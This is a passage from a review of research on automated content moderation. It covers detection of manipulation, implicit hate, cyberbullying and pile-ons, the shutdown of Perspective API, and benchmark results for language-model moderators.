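In the 2024 tests on film dialogues, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo found 68% of the manipulative ones, and 79% of its flags were correct. But more than two-thirds of the test dialogues were manipulative. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on the whole film collection and checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged, they judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative. They noticed that the model often mistook swearing for manipulation.

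It was also poor at identifying the more deniable techniques. It found 86% of the cases that annotators had labelled as denial, but only 18% of the dialogues it flagged for denial had that label. For playing the victim, that share was 6%.

Gao and colleagues tested newer models. In the table, which is calculated from their results, the first figure in each cell is the share of manipulative dialogues that the model missed, and the second is the share of harmless dialogues that it wrongly flagged.

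| Model | Films | Web videos | Courtroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% / 82% | 6% / 84% | 60% / 4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 4% / 80% | 6% / 84% | 54% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% / 64% | 29% / 57% | 60% / 1% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, after training | 10% / 47% | 10% / 43% | 1% / 21% |

On films and web videos, GPT-5 Chat missed very few manipulative dialogues because it flagged nearly everything. Its accuracy was 73% on the films and 71% on the videos, while a program that flagged every dialogue would have scored 69% and 70%. But on the courtroom exchanges, it missed more than half of the manipulative ones.

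Gao and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the models treat leading questions and pressure as normal in court, while the annotators counted them as manipulation. The last row of the table, for MiniCPM3-4B, is consistent with this. The researchers trained this much smaller model on labelled dialogues, extra dialogues written by a larger model, and explanations of correct and mistaken judgements. After training, it missed only one of the 127 manipulative courtroom exchanges. The courtroom labels must therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn but that differs from how GPT-5 Chat classifies manipulation by default. A platform that prompts a language model to "flag manipulation" without examples could get either kind of error, depending on the setting.

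These tests used only dialogues on which all three annotators agreed, which excludes 27% of the film corpus and 33% of the web-video corpus. Results on the disputed dialogues would almost certainly be worse. But many of the harmless dialogues were included because a phrase search or a classifier had flagged them as suspicious, so the models should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversation. All three untrained models also have newer successors, which may do better.

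### Missed hate and false alarms

The best 2021 classifier for implicit hate, a version of BERT, found 73% of the hateful tweets, and 68% of the tweets it flagged were hateful. It seemed to do surprisingly well on irony and threats.

| Category | Share of examples that researchers added later | Share that BERT missed |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and intimidation | 91% | 5.5% |
| Irony | 83% | 9.3% |
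| Inferiority | 72% | 12.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 9% | 23.3% |
| White grievance | 5% | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | 7% | 36.3% |

The middle column suggests why. The first round of labelling produced only 57 threats and 134 ironic tweets. To get more, ElSherief and colleagues used a BERT classifier to find likely candidates and took posts from other datasets. They warn that candidates chosen by a classifier may be easier to classify. The three categories with the lowest miss rates are the ones that consist mostly of added examples, so the model may actually be poor at detecting irony.

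The researchers also read 100 of the hateful tweets that the model missed. In 15% of them, the meaning depended on a coded symbol, such as the triple parentheses that antisemites put around names. In 19%, it depended on an implied connection, as in "I like him and he's white". The model also tended to flag harmless tweets that contained words like "Jew" and "Black", because those words are common in the hateful tweets. Early toxicity models had flagged the word "gay" in much the same way.

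Commercial moderation services have the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of several of them, found that they relied too heavily on words for identity groups. They flagged too much text that contained these words and were poor at detecting implicit hate that didn't. Perspective and Microsoft's service were the worst at detecting implicit hate.

General-purpose language models haven't clearly solved either problem. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examines cases where OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged comments that people had judged benign. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) adds that language models may even flag statements that oppose hate. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the hate-group tweets directly,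 and its F1 on hateful tweets was 0.65, no better than that of a small trained classifier that received only the tweet. On the finer categories, Gemini's macro F1 was 0.26, about half the small classifier's 0.51.

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate-speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, though this figure doesn't measure how well their systems work. The review also found that 35.7% of the studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Such analysis matters because a single overall score can hide that false alarms fall mainly on posts that mention certain groups.

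### The risk of reading in hostile intent

If a polite sentence can hide hostility, an annotator who is looking for hostility may find it in any message. Harmless wording no longer counts in the sender's favour, and neither does a denial, since a hostile sender would also deny the hidden meaning. Breitfeller and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted microaggression research for a lack of objectivity, and cite a 2017 article by the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld.

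The corpora offer some support for this worry. Crowd-workers labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, but the trained assistants judged about 15% of these not hateful. In most cases one assistant disagreed with a majority of three crowd-workers, so it isn't certain who was right. But all the tweets came from the accounts of hate groups and their followers, where a suspicious reading should be correct more often than elsewhere.

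Some of the implications that annotators wrote also go well beyond the text. For example, one annotator wrote that a tweet predicting that "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere" implies "minorities want to take over the world". The tweet's author may have meant exactly that, but the text is only a claim about population.

The definition of manipulation creates a similar difficulty, because much ordinary persuasion is also meant to change someone's perception for the speaker's benefit. Wang and colleagues list "persuasion or seduction" among the techniques. In one film dialogue labelled manipulative, a character tries to win Logan over to the mutants' cause by calling it a matter of survival, but someone who sincerely believed this could make the same argument.

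Refusing to label covert hostility, however, would in practice mean treating all of it as harmless. That would mostly benefit people who choose their words so that they can deny what they meant.

### How well the safeguards work

Relying on targets' reports is one safeguard, since the target often knows the history, and a remark can hurt even if the sender meant no harm. But targets can also misread remarks. As a partial check, Breitfeller and colleagues mixed 59 of the reported gender-related remarks with other comments and asked crd-workers to rate how offensive each was. On the whole, the workers found the reported remarks somewhat offensive, between the comments the researchers had chosen as clearly harmless and those they had chosen as clearly offensive. This comparison was easier than one between the reported remarks and innocent ones in similar words, which the study didn't include.

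For *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), researchers labelled racist remarks and people's recollections of such remarks separately, then had Black workshop participants verify the labels. The participants could draw on experience that other annotators may lack, though they probably didn't know the history behind each remark.

Researchers can also use several annotators and keep their disagreements, so that a vote of two to one doesn't look as certain as a unanimous one. Fractional labels improved the Wikipedia attack classifier, but none of the studies that introduced the three main corpora repeated that test on indirect aggression. Wang and colleagues made one version of their corpus from unanimous labels and another from majority labels. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 65.7% on the first and 63.2% on the second, which suggests that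 disputed dialogues are harder to classify but doesn't show whether keeping the disagreements improves a classifier.

Gao and colleagues had annotators rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but trained and tested their models on unanimous yes-or-no labels. They also accepted only annotators who matched at least 85% of the labels in a sample of unanimously labelled film dialogues. This probably improved consistency, but it also removed people with a different idea of manipulation, so high agreement among the remaining annotators is weak evidence that they weren't all reading the same thing into the dialogues.

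The third safeguard is to label a remark's effect instead of its intent. Breitfeller and colleagues tested a version of this on Reddit. Crowd-workers imagined they had written a post, read a reply to it, and rated how offensive they found the reply. As the researchers expected, women and non-binary people on average rated gender-related microaggressions as more offensive than men did, and the gap was significantly larger than for openly offensive comments. But there were many exceptions, including reported remarks that offended men much more.

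The researchers then trained one classifier to predict this gap and another to predict offensiveness in general. Crowd-workers rated the 2,000 replies that the two classifiers ranked highest, and the researchers read the 120 with the largest gaps between the groups. They found 13 microaggressions among these (10.8%), compared with 6 among 200 random replies (3%).

The procedure as a whole therefore finds more microaggressions than random sampling, but only 6 of the 13 came from the gap classifier. The other 7 came from the offensiveness classifier, and these numbers are too small to tell which classifier is better. People also still have to interpret hidden meanings, because the researchers decided which of the 120 replies were microaggressions.

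## Tweets labelled for repetition and power, and the problem of pile-ons

Knowing how two people get on helps in deciding whether a polite message between them hides an insult. The corpora of indirect aggression rarely record that relationship, and the session corpora combined repetition and power into a single judgement about bullying. Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, asked annotators about repetition and power separately. They then tested whether a classifier could predict the annotators' answers from the two users' contacts and past messages.

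### Five criteria for each tweet

Ziems and colleagues collected 1.3 million tweets and kept the 280,301 original English ones that mentioned another user. An existing classifier marked 9,803 of these as aggressive, and 6,897 were still online when labelling began. Three crowd-workers judged each tweet after reading its thread and up to 15 recent messages from its author to other people in the thread. The researchers then dropped tweets with a missing thread or no identifiable target, which left 5,537.

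| Criterion | What workers had to decide | Share of tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | Could the wording seem hostile, whatever the author meant? | 74.8% | 0.23 |
| Repetition | Had the target received at least two aggressive messages, from the author or others in the thread? | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| Harmful intent | Did the author mean to hurt the target, who didn't take it as a joke? | 16.1% | 0.42 |
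| Visibility to peers | Had anyone besides the target liked, shared or answered the author's messages? | 30.1% | 0.51 |
| Power of target | Was there strong evidence that the target was more powerful? | 34.3% | 0.37 |
| Power of author | Was there strong evidence that the author was more powerful? | 3.1% | 0.10 |

Workers hardly agreed on repetition, even though labelling it should mostly have required counting. They spent a median of 61 seconds on each thread, which is not long to read the thread and the extra messages and answer every question.

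In these tweets, the target also had more power than the author eleven times as often as the reverse, presumably because many people tweet at celebrities. Olweus's definition of bullying requires the opposite imbalance. Workers also said whether they personally considered each tweet cyberbullying, and they seem to have judged mainly by whether it was meant to hurt. Their answers correlated strongly with harmful intent (0.68), weakly with repetition (0.27) and not at all with the author's power (−0.02).

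It is unclear how many tweets were labelled cyberbullying, because Ziems and colleagues give the share both as 0.7% of all tweets and as 10.5% of the aggressive ones, which would be about 8% of all tweets. The higher figure is more believable, because workers gave the same label to 2.7% of a small sample that had not been filtered for aggression.

### Relational cues and how they mislead

Mutual following is the simplest sign of friendship. If two people follow each other, an insult between them is more likely to be a joke. Ziems and colleagues saved the lists needed to check this but did not use mutual following as a feature. Using it would have misled them about school bullying, because classmates often follow each other whether they get on or not, so Maya's four classmates would probably look like her friends.

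A related cue is the overlap between two people's contacts. One of the study's five versions is

out(a, t) = accounts that both a and t follow / accounts that a or t follows

where a is the author and t the target. If each follows 100 accounts and they have 40 in common, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. The other versions use followers, or compare the accounts one person follows with the other person's followers. A high overlap suggests that two people belong to the same social circle, but so do most people who exclude each other from parties or spread rumours about each other.

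The overlap can be low just because the author or the target is famous. One version of the measure divides by a total that includes all the target's followers. If the author follows 200 accounts and the target has a million followers, the overlap can't exceed 0.0002, even if all 200 accounts follow the target.

Earlier exchanges give more direct evidence of a relationship. A long exchange suggests friendship, though it may also be a feud. If there are no earlier messages, the sender may be a stranger attacking someone, a stranger asking a question, or a classmate who normally talks to the target at school. The researchers had only public tweets, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

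They also compared the vocabulary of the two users' past tweets. Aggressive messages were less often harmful between people who wrote about similar things, which fits the idea that friends insult each other playfully. But similar vocabulary doesn't always indicate friendship, since fans of rival football clubs also write about similar things.

The direction of mentions separates one-sided contact from conversation. Users who posted harmful tweets had sent their targets more messages than users who posted harmless ones, and had received fewer in return. The difference in messages received was larger. One would expect this pattern from a former partner who won't stop writing, but also from a fan writing to a singer who never answers. If a target of harassment argues back, the contact looks mutual.

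The finding is also partly circular. Workers were told to mark intent as harmful only if the target had not responded agreeably, and a target who never replies always meets that condition.

Finally, if one person has a much larger audience than another, that suggests they have more power. Someone with 200,000 followers can turn a crowd against someone with 200 without writing an insult. But follower counts don't measure popularity in a classroom, and a large following doesn't protect a singer from abuse by thousands of small accounts.

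### What the cues add to the text

Ziems and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each criterion. The text features were words, short word sequences, and measures of sentiment and style. The social features included the cues above, the novelty of the tweet's wording for its author, and counts of likes, repliers and aggressive messages in the thread. The last column, added for comparison, is the approximate F1 of a program that flags every tweet.

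| Criterion | F1, text | F1, social features | F1, both | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive language | 83.5% | 62.3% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Repetition | 9.4% | 24.7% | 28.7% | 12.4% |
| Harmful intent | 46.7% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 27.7% |
| Visibility to peers | 25.5% | 47.4% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| Target more powerful | 47.0% | 77.9% | 73.9% | 51.1% |
| Author more powerful | 2.2% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

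The result for harmful intent is the most useful. Text and social features did about equally well separately, but combining them raised precision from 49.4% to 55.3% and recall from 44.4% to 52.7%, so the social features must contain information that the wording doesn't.

The gain on the target's power is larger but less interesting, because the classifier may have learned little more than the researchers' instruction to workers that celebrities are more powerful than ordinary users. The target's follower count had the most weight in that classifier.

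Repetition remained hard to detect. Even with all the features, fewer than a third of the classifier's flags were correct, and it missed about three-quarters of the cases. Because the workers agreed so little, some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels.

The result for visibility is the strangest, because the classifier did hardly better than flagging every tweet even though its features included the numbers of likes, shares and repliers, which almost determine the label. A random forest, which can easily learn a rule such as "at least one like", did no better. The labels were probably unreliable, or the counts had changed between the download and the labelling.

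These are simple classifiers from 2020, and Ziems and colleagues themselves did not consider them ready for use. Huang and colleagues say that most research still deals with isolated posts.

### Harassment by people who each write once

All these cues describe a pair of people. In a pile-on, many people each send the same target one or a few messages in a short time, so the target may have no history with any of the senders.

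Alice Marwick's theory of morally motivated networked harassment explains how a pile-on can happen without a plan. Someone with a large audience, the amplifier, accuses a person of a moral transgression, and members of the audience then attack that person. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of harassed researchers, found that this theory could describe every type of networked harassment it observed. The amplifiers were mostly journalists, politicians and political commentators. The study also distinguishes cases by whether the amplifier believes the accusation and whether anyone coordinates the attacks.

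People who send pile-on messages may not realise that they are part of a crowd. *The View from the Other Side* (2017) reports interviews with members of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum linked to the Gamergate controversy over video games. Some felt that messages from one user on one network were not harassment, because the recipient could block the account. But pile-on messages are often private, so a sender can't see that the target is getting hundreds of similar ones. The target may feel threatened even if no single message is seriously threatening.

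Suppose a lecturer called Lena posts a remark about a novel, and an account with 200,000 followers quotes it with the words "imagine teaching students this". Within three hours, 400 people each send her one hostile message. Of the 400 people, 120 reply to her post, 90 comment on her older posts, 110 mention her in their own posts and 80 send private messages.

Counting messages by pairs of users shows no repetition, because each sender wrote to Lena only once. A single message would not normally amount to a course of conduct by its sender either. A session model could detect the 120 replies under the original post but would miss the other 280 messages, and it would miss them all if everyone had written privately. The whole attack appears only in Lena's inbox, meaning every reply, mention and private message that reaches her.

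A simple measure of a pile-on is therefore

N(v, t) = number of different people who sent v a hostile message in the w hours before t

where v is the target and w is the length of the window. This count can work even with a poor message-level classifier. If the classifier recognises only 30% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones, it will flag about 120 of the messages to Lena. It will flag about four of 400 messages congratulating someone on a new baby. Unlike Maya's week, a pile-on contains enough messages for a weak signal to accumulate.

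The count still doesn't show whether the crowd is doing anything wrong, because a minister who closes a hospital may also get 400 angry messages in three hours.

### Detecting pile-ons from volume and timing

Most detection studies do not count all the abusive messages a target receives. *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram* (2018) counted hostile comments per hour on 501 posts that had received at least one, and sorted the posts into four groups by timing and volume. In two of the groups, the first hostile comment came almost immediately, but one group received roughly three times as many hostile comments as the other. An early hostile comment is therefore a poor guide to how many will follow. The counts also exclude hostility that the account owner receives anywhere else.

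*Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that counts people as well as messages to detect firestorms, which are sudden waves of outrage against a person, company or group. A language model rereads a growing Reddit thread after every five comments, up to a hundred, and estimates the share of negative comments, the level of escalation and the number of people adding to the conflict. The system raises an alarm when all three estimates pass their thresholds and the model also classifies the thread as an emerging or ongoing firestorm.

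Shala and colleagues report high recall and early warnings on a dataset of 100 firestorm threads and 100 calm ones. But 85 of the calm threads came from science forums, and none of the firestorms did. Labelling every science thread calm and every other thread a firestorm would classify 92.5% of the threads correctly without using the comments. The system also measures anger in a thread, and the person or company that people are angry about may never see that thread.

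In *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*, Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2020) used changes in language to look for the starting points of 21 Twitter firestorms. A platform has the harder task of distinguishing a firestorm from all the other sudden bursts of messages.

Another approach looks for groups of accounts that act together. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for accounts that mentioned the same people and joined the same conversations within a short window. The search found 142 groups, most with two accounts and none with more than five. The heavily connected accounts turned out to be just very active users who mentioned many people. The method also seems badly suited to spontaneous pile-ons, because two of Lena's attackers may have nothing in common except one message to her.

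*Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* comes closer to capturing what a target receives, because it introduces methods to detect the targets of attacks as well as the accounts involved. However, it studies organised campaigns that Twitter had already identified, so its results may not carry over to pile-ons that nobody organised.

### What Meta and Ofcom ask for

Facebook considered the problem at an internal policy meeting in June 2021. The slides, *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), acknowledge that there was no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading, meaning mass attacks on one target. They also warn that large groups may write to one person as a form of activism. Outside experts told the company that coordinated attacks could do more damage than spontaneous ones, but some said the two would be hard to tell apart.

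The company responded by assessing who the attackers are, how far they coordinate, what they do and whom they target. Every policy it recommended required some coordination, if only calls to action or encouragement. It announced the new rules that October in Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021). The following month, Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) gave the example of a state-sponsored group that uses private groups to organise mass posting on dissidents' profiles. In that case, the evidence of coordination is in the private groups, so someone reading only the posts on the profiles might never find it.

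Meta's current *Bullying and Harassment* policy provides for removing "directed mass harassment". It protects people at heightened risk of offline harm, including minors, human rights defenders and election officials, anywhere on the platform. It protects everyone else only on personal surfaces such as inboxes and profiles, and only from content that breaks the bullying rules for private individuals or is objectionable and concerns a protected characteristic. Meta also disables accounts that take part in mass harassment by state-linked or adversarial networks. Meta needs additional information or context to enforce any of these rules.

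Lena could easily fall outside them. The account that quoted her never asked anyone to write to her, so there may be no direction to prove. Maya is in the protected group because she is a minor, but four classmates would hardly count as a mass. A separate rule against repeated unwanted contact might help her more, though it wouldn't stop 400 people who each write once.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, addresses pile-ons in its guidance on the safety of women and girls. *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) describes them as groups ganging up to target a woman or group of women with abuse, threats or hate. Ofcom recommends that companies consider limiting the volume of posts, letting users block or mute many accounts at once, and providing better tools for making and tracking multiple reports.

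Bulk blocking and reporting suit pile-ons because they let the target deal with all the messages at once, without proving that anyone coordinated. A cap on messages per sender would stop one person from posting fifty insults, but not fifty people from posting one each. To limit those, a platform would have to cap how many messages from strangers can reach one person in an hour, which would also hold back supportive messages from strangers.

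The guidance is voluntary, and The Independent reported that the organisation Internet Matters wants the government to make it mandatory. Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on what companies have done.

### Surveillance and guilt by association

A serious objection to relational detection is that it requires a platform to watch people who have done nothing wrong. To study 9,803 tweets, Ziems and colleagues collected data from 21,329 accounts, including people the tweets only mentioned. They saved complete contact lists and up to four years of posts by the people who wrote the tweets. Workers later judged that about a quarter of the labelled tweets weren't aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that sharing such data raises privacy issues.

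The classifiers can also treat people unequally. Other things being equal, the classifier for harmful intent gave higher scores to authors with fewer followers, so two people could post the same sentence and get different scores. Features based on contacts raise a similar problem, because people don't control who their contacts follow.

One reply is that ignoring relationships also harms innocent people, because a text-only classifier is more likely to get friends penalized for swearing at each other. Adding social features made flags for harmful intent more accurate, but 45% of those flags were still wrong, in a sample already filtered for aggressive language. In the unfiltered sample, only 1.4% of tweets showed harmful intent. At that base rate, with the same error rates, only about one flag in twelve would be correct. A flag that unreliable might justify asking a moderator to read the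 conversation, but not an automatic penalty.

Another reply is to limit what the platform examines and how it uses the result. The overlap measures need only the two users' contact lists, not a map of the whole network, though Ziems and colleagues chose them mainly because they take little computation. Facebook's 2021 proposal required an additional internal review before the company could take down a network. For mass harassment in private messages, the company proposed restricting the sender's use of Messenger.

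The objection applies much less to counting the messages one person receives. The target already has the messages, and could choose whether to turn the count on. In a response to Ofcom's consultation, the Integrity Institute, Council on Technology and Social Cohesion and USC Neely Center called pile-ons a "user sided" harm and supported measures to protect the people who face them. If the count was high, a platform could hold back messages from strangers until the target wanted to read them. It would not have to decide which of the 400 senders were harassers, or look up who they follow.

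## The corpora compared, and what follows for moderation systems

Each of the main corpora leaves out information a moderator would want about a quarrel. The fourth column of the table lists the context researchers could give a classifier along with the labelled item. A slash separates annotators who saw only the message from those who also saw the conversation.

| Corpus | Unit labelled | Context annotators saw | Context in the data | Sender, target, repetition | Share abusive |
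|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attack comments | Comment | None | None, but the edit history is public | Kind of target | 11.7% |
| Wikipedia replies, small set | Comment | None / parent and title | Parent and title | None | 4.4% / 6.4% |
| Tweets with threads | Tweet | None / earlier tweets | Earlier tweets | None | 18.4% / 10.0% |
| News-site comments | Comment | None / parent | Parent | None | 7.2% / 1.2% |
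| Reddit reply pairs | Reply | None / parent | Parent | None | 25% / 28% |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD) | Title, post or comment | Earlier thread | Thread | Kind of target | About 17% |
| Instagram and Vine | Session | Whole session | Whole session | Sender; repetition only as part of "bullying" | 29% and 31% |
| SCCD | Session and comment | Whole session | Session, times, reply links | Sender; individual or group target | Over half of sessions, a quarter of comments |
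| Italian role-played chats | Message | Whole chat | Whole chat | Sender's role | 30% |
| French role-played chats | Message | Whole chat | Whole chat | Roles of sender and target | 37% |
| *SynBullying* | Message | Whole chat, read by GPT-4o | Whole chat | Sender's role | 35% to 54% |
| Derailment corpora | Conversation | Whole conversation | Comments before the attack | Sender | 50% by design |
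| Reported microaggressions | Target's account | The account | The account | As the target remembers them | All |
| Implicit hate tweets | Tweet | None | None | Target group | 38% |
| Film dialogues | Dialogue | The extract | The extract | Two unnamed speakers | Over two-thirds |
| Tweets with five criteria | Tweet | Thread and sender's recent messages | Thread, contacts, past posts | All three | 75% aggressive |

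### What each corpus can test

Annotators labelled the same messages with and without the conversation in the small Wikipedia set, the tweets with threads, the news-site comments and the Reddit reply pairs. Researchers can use these labels to test whether context changes a message's meaning, but none of the four datasets cleanly separates this effect from ordinary disagreement between annotators. CAD offers weaker evidence, because its annotators only reported whether they had needed the thread.

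The session corpora, the role-played chats and the derailment corpora keep messages in order, so a model can learn how hostility develops within one conversation. None of them follows the same people from one conversation to the next. Only the corpus of tweets labeled for five criteria has a separate label for repetition, and annotators barely agreed on that label.

Those tweets also have the most information about relationships, though mainly between celebrities and strangers. The role-played chats record only assigned roles, but an addition to the Instagram corpus supplies roles for real users. For *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025), five annotators labelled each of the 35,364 comments in 438 sessions and identified each session's main victim. Roles could change within a session, and one user appears as an aggressive defender, an aggressive victim and a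 non-aggressive victim. The researchers chose only sessions that most of the original annotators had called bullying, so a classifier could learn from these labels who bullied whom, but not whether any bullying took place.

The Wikipedia attack comments and the implicit hate tweets can't be used to test any of these things. The film dialogues can show pressure building over a few lines, but little else.

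The differences in the last column make scores from different corpora hard to compare. A classifier that catches 63% of abuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless items would have a precision of 97% on the tweets with five criteria and 13% on the news-site comments as judged in context.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API, the best-known service for scoring single comments, closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and a change in its own mission. It doesn't give the lack of context as a reason, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

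The closure affects researchers as well as websites. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 compared Perspective with labelled data, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter their training text. The remaining 18 were critiques.

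Hartmann and colleagues object that Perspective gives the same text the same score whoever writes it and whoever receives it. Context would help with the worst failures they describe, such as flagging people who answer hate speech or reclaim a slur. They also report an undocumented limit: the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If this limit already applied in 2020 and 2021, it may have spoiled some of the experiments that joined a parent post to a comment, because Perspective would have scored little or none of a comment placed after a long parent post.

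Its scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments in which half were toxic. If a score s were the correct probability of toxicity in that set, the probability on a site where a share b of comments is toxic would be

p = s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)(1 − b))

If 1% of a site's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 has only about an 8% chance of being toxic. This assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, which they may not.

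Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun old measurements, so Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

They want any successor to accept the sender, the target and the earlier conversation as input, and to report when that information is missing. This would be an improvement, because a score without a warning looks equally certain whether or not the system had that information. It would also require collecting more personal data, as they acknowledge, and the surveillance objection to relational cues would apply.

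The position paper doesn't test a replacement for Perspective. Perspective may also look worse than its competitors partly because Jigsaw published more about it. In one evaluation the paper cites, Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech on real platforms but still beat the academic models. Replacing it with another message-level classifier could therefore make moderation worse.

### Five moderation benchmarks, four of them made of single posts

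Language models can read a whole thread together with a community's written rules, but most tests don't require them to. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) used five datasets in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

| Dataset | Items tested | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| OLID | 14,046 tweets | Offensive or not |
| HateXplain | 14,123 social media posts | Offensive or normal |
| ModerationBench | 3,689 Bluesky posts, with images described in words | Safe or unsafe |
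| HateModerate | 3,302 sentences | Which of 41 Facebook hate-speech policies, if any |
| PluRule | 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments | Which of the community's rules, if any |

Only *PluRule* includes conversations. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built it from public comments in which Reddit moderators told users which rule they had broken. They paired each offending comment with one from the same discussion that no moderator had challenged, choosing pairs that shared as much of the thread as possible. The full benchmark has 13,371 pairs from 1,989 communities.

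Only one comment in each pair broke a rule, so a model can't score well just by recognising a heated topic or hostile thread, as classifiers may have done on CAD.

Mazzoni and Failla tested two systems, Jev and Laya, without giving them the threads. Both are "System One Models", which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability rather than a written answer. The researchers varied whether the systems received the written rules and five similar past decisions. Past decisions provide community context by showing how moderators apply a rule, but they contain nothing about the quarrel in question.

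On the PluRule test pairs, Jev chose the right answer 48.4% of the time with the rules alone and 53.6% when it also had past decisions. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. In the six communities with the most data, past decisions raised accuracy more, from 52.7% to 65.1%. The overall gain was probably smaller because 1,128 of the 1,989 communities have no training examples to draw past decisions from.

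Jev also gives a confidence score for each decision, which a platform could use to decide which cases need human review. On the test pairs, 41% of decisions scored at least 80%, and 67.6% of those were right, so a platform that automated only those decisions would still get about a third of them wrong. On the Bluesky posts, 71.9% of decisions met the same threshold, and 94.3% of those were right.

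### GPT-5.2 with the whole thread

Kachwala and colleagues tested models on full conversations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the community's description and rules in every condition. They then added the earlier comments, the original post, labels showing who wrote what, and finally any images.

| Information added | Chose the broken rule | Cleared the harmless comment | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
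| Comment only | 40.9% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| Earlier comments | 42.8% | 69.7% | 56.2% |
| Original post | 42.2% | 72.4% | 57.3% |
| Who wrote what | 43.3% | 72.1% | 57.7% |
| Images | 42.6% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

Adding the earlier comments raised accuracy by 1.2 points, about the same gain as for much smaller classifiers on other Reddit data. With all the context included, the model improved more at recognizing harmless comments than at identifying which rule a comment broke.

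The scores understate how well models detect abuse. In a discussion of a hotel development in Santa Monica, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had cited one against calling people paid shills. The benchmark counts this as an error, although a moderator would have stepped in under either rule. Kachwala and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.2 detected a violation, whichever rule it chose.

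Its false alarms are a more serious problem. With the full context, it wrongly flagged 27.3% of the harmless comments as breaking a rule. On a forum where 5% of comments broke a rule, only about 16% of the model's flags would be right, even if it caught every violation. As with the derailment forecasts, ordinary comments would probably cause fewer false alarms. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may also do better.

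PluRule also can't test repetition beyond a single thread, because the researchers did not collect users' histories, for privacy reasons. They point out that detecting repeat offenders would require those histories. Moderators often remove serious offences without leaving a public explanation, so the benchmark probably contains too high a proportion of mild ones.

Two other tests cover different parts of the problem. *GMP* (2026) gives models single pieces of content under changing rules, such as those for a news livestream or an esports chat, so it tests community norms without any conversation. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines moderation of images and text, including whether the available evidence is sufficient for a decision. Judging that would matter in cases like Aisha's, where the chat doesn't show who was missing from the sleepover.

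*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a small open model to label whole GitHub conversations. The model's instructions distinguished hostility towards people from harsh criticism of code, but they defined a conversation as toxic if it contained hostile language. One rude comment was enough, so the model only had to find the worst comment, even though it read the entire conversation.

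### What the Oversight Board asked

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI models in moderation. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for human reviewers. But they warned that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones.

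The Oversight Board then opened a consultation with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October. The Board asked how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, and when a case should go to a person. It also asked how models can analyse context without bias or invented details, and how companies should handle audits and appeals. Its report will draw on confidential early access to Meta's system.

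"Contextual analysis" could mean reading the thread, checking the sender's record or knowing about a local conflict, and the Board didn't specify which. In its response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, raised both coded language, such as a juice-box emoji used to refer to Jews, and popular accounts that repeatedly post hate. A model needs background knowledge to interpret the emoji and an account's history to identify a repeat offender.

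### How Reddit moderators judge intent

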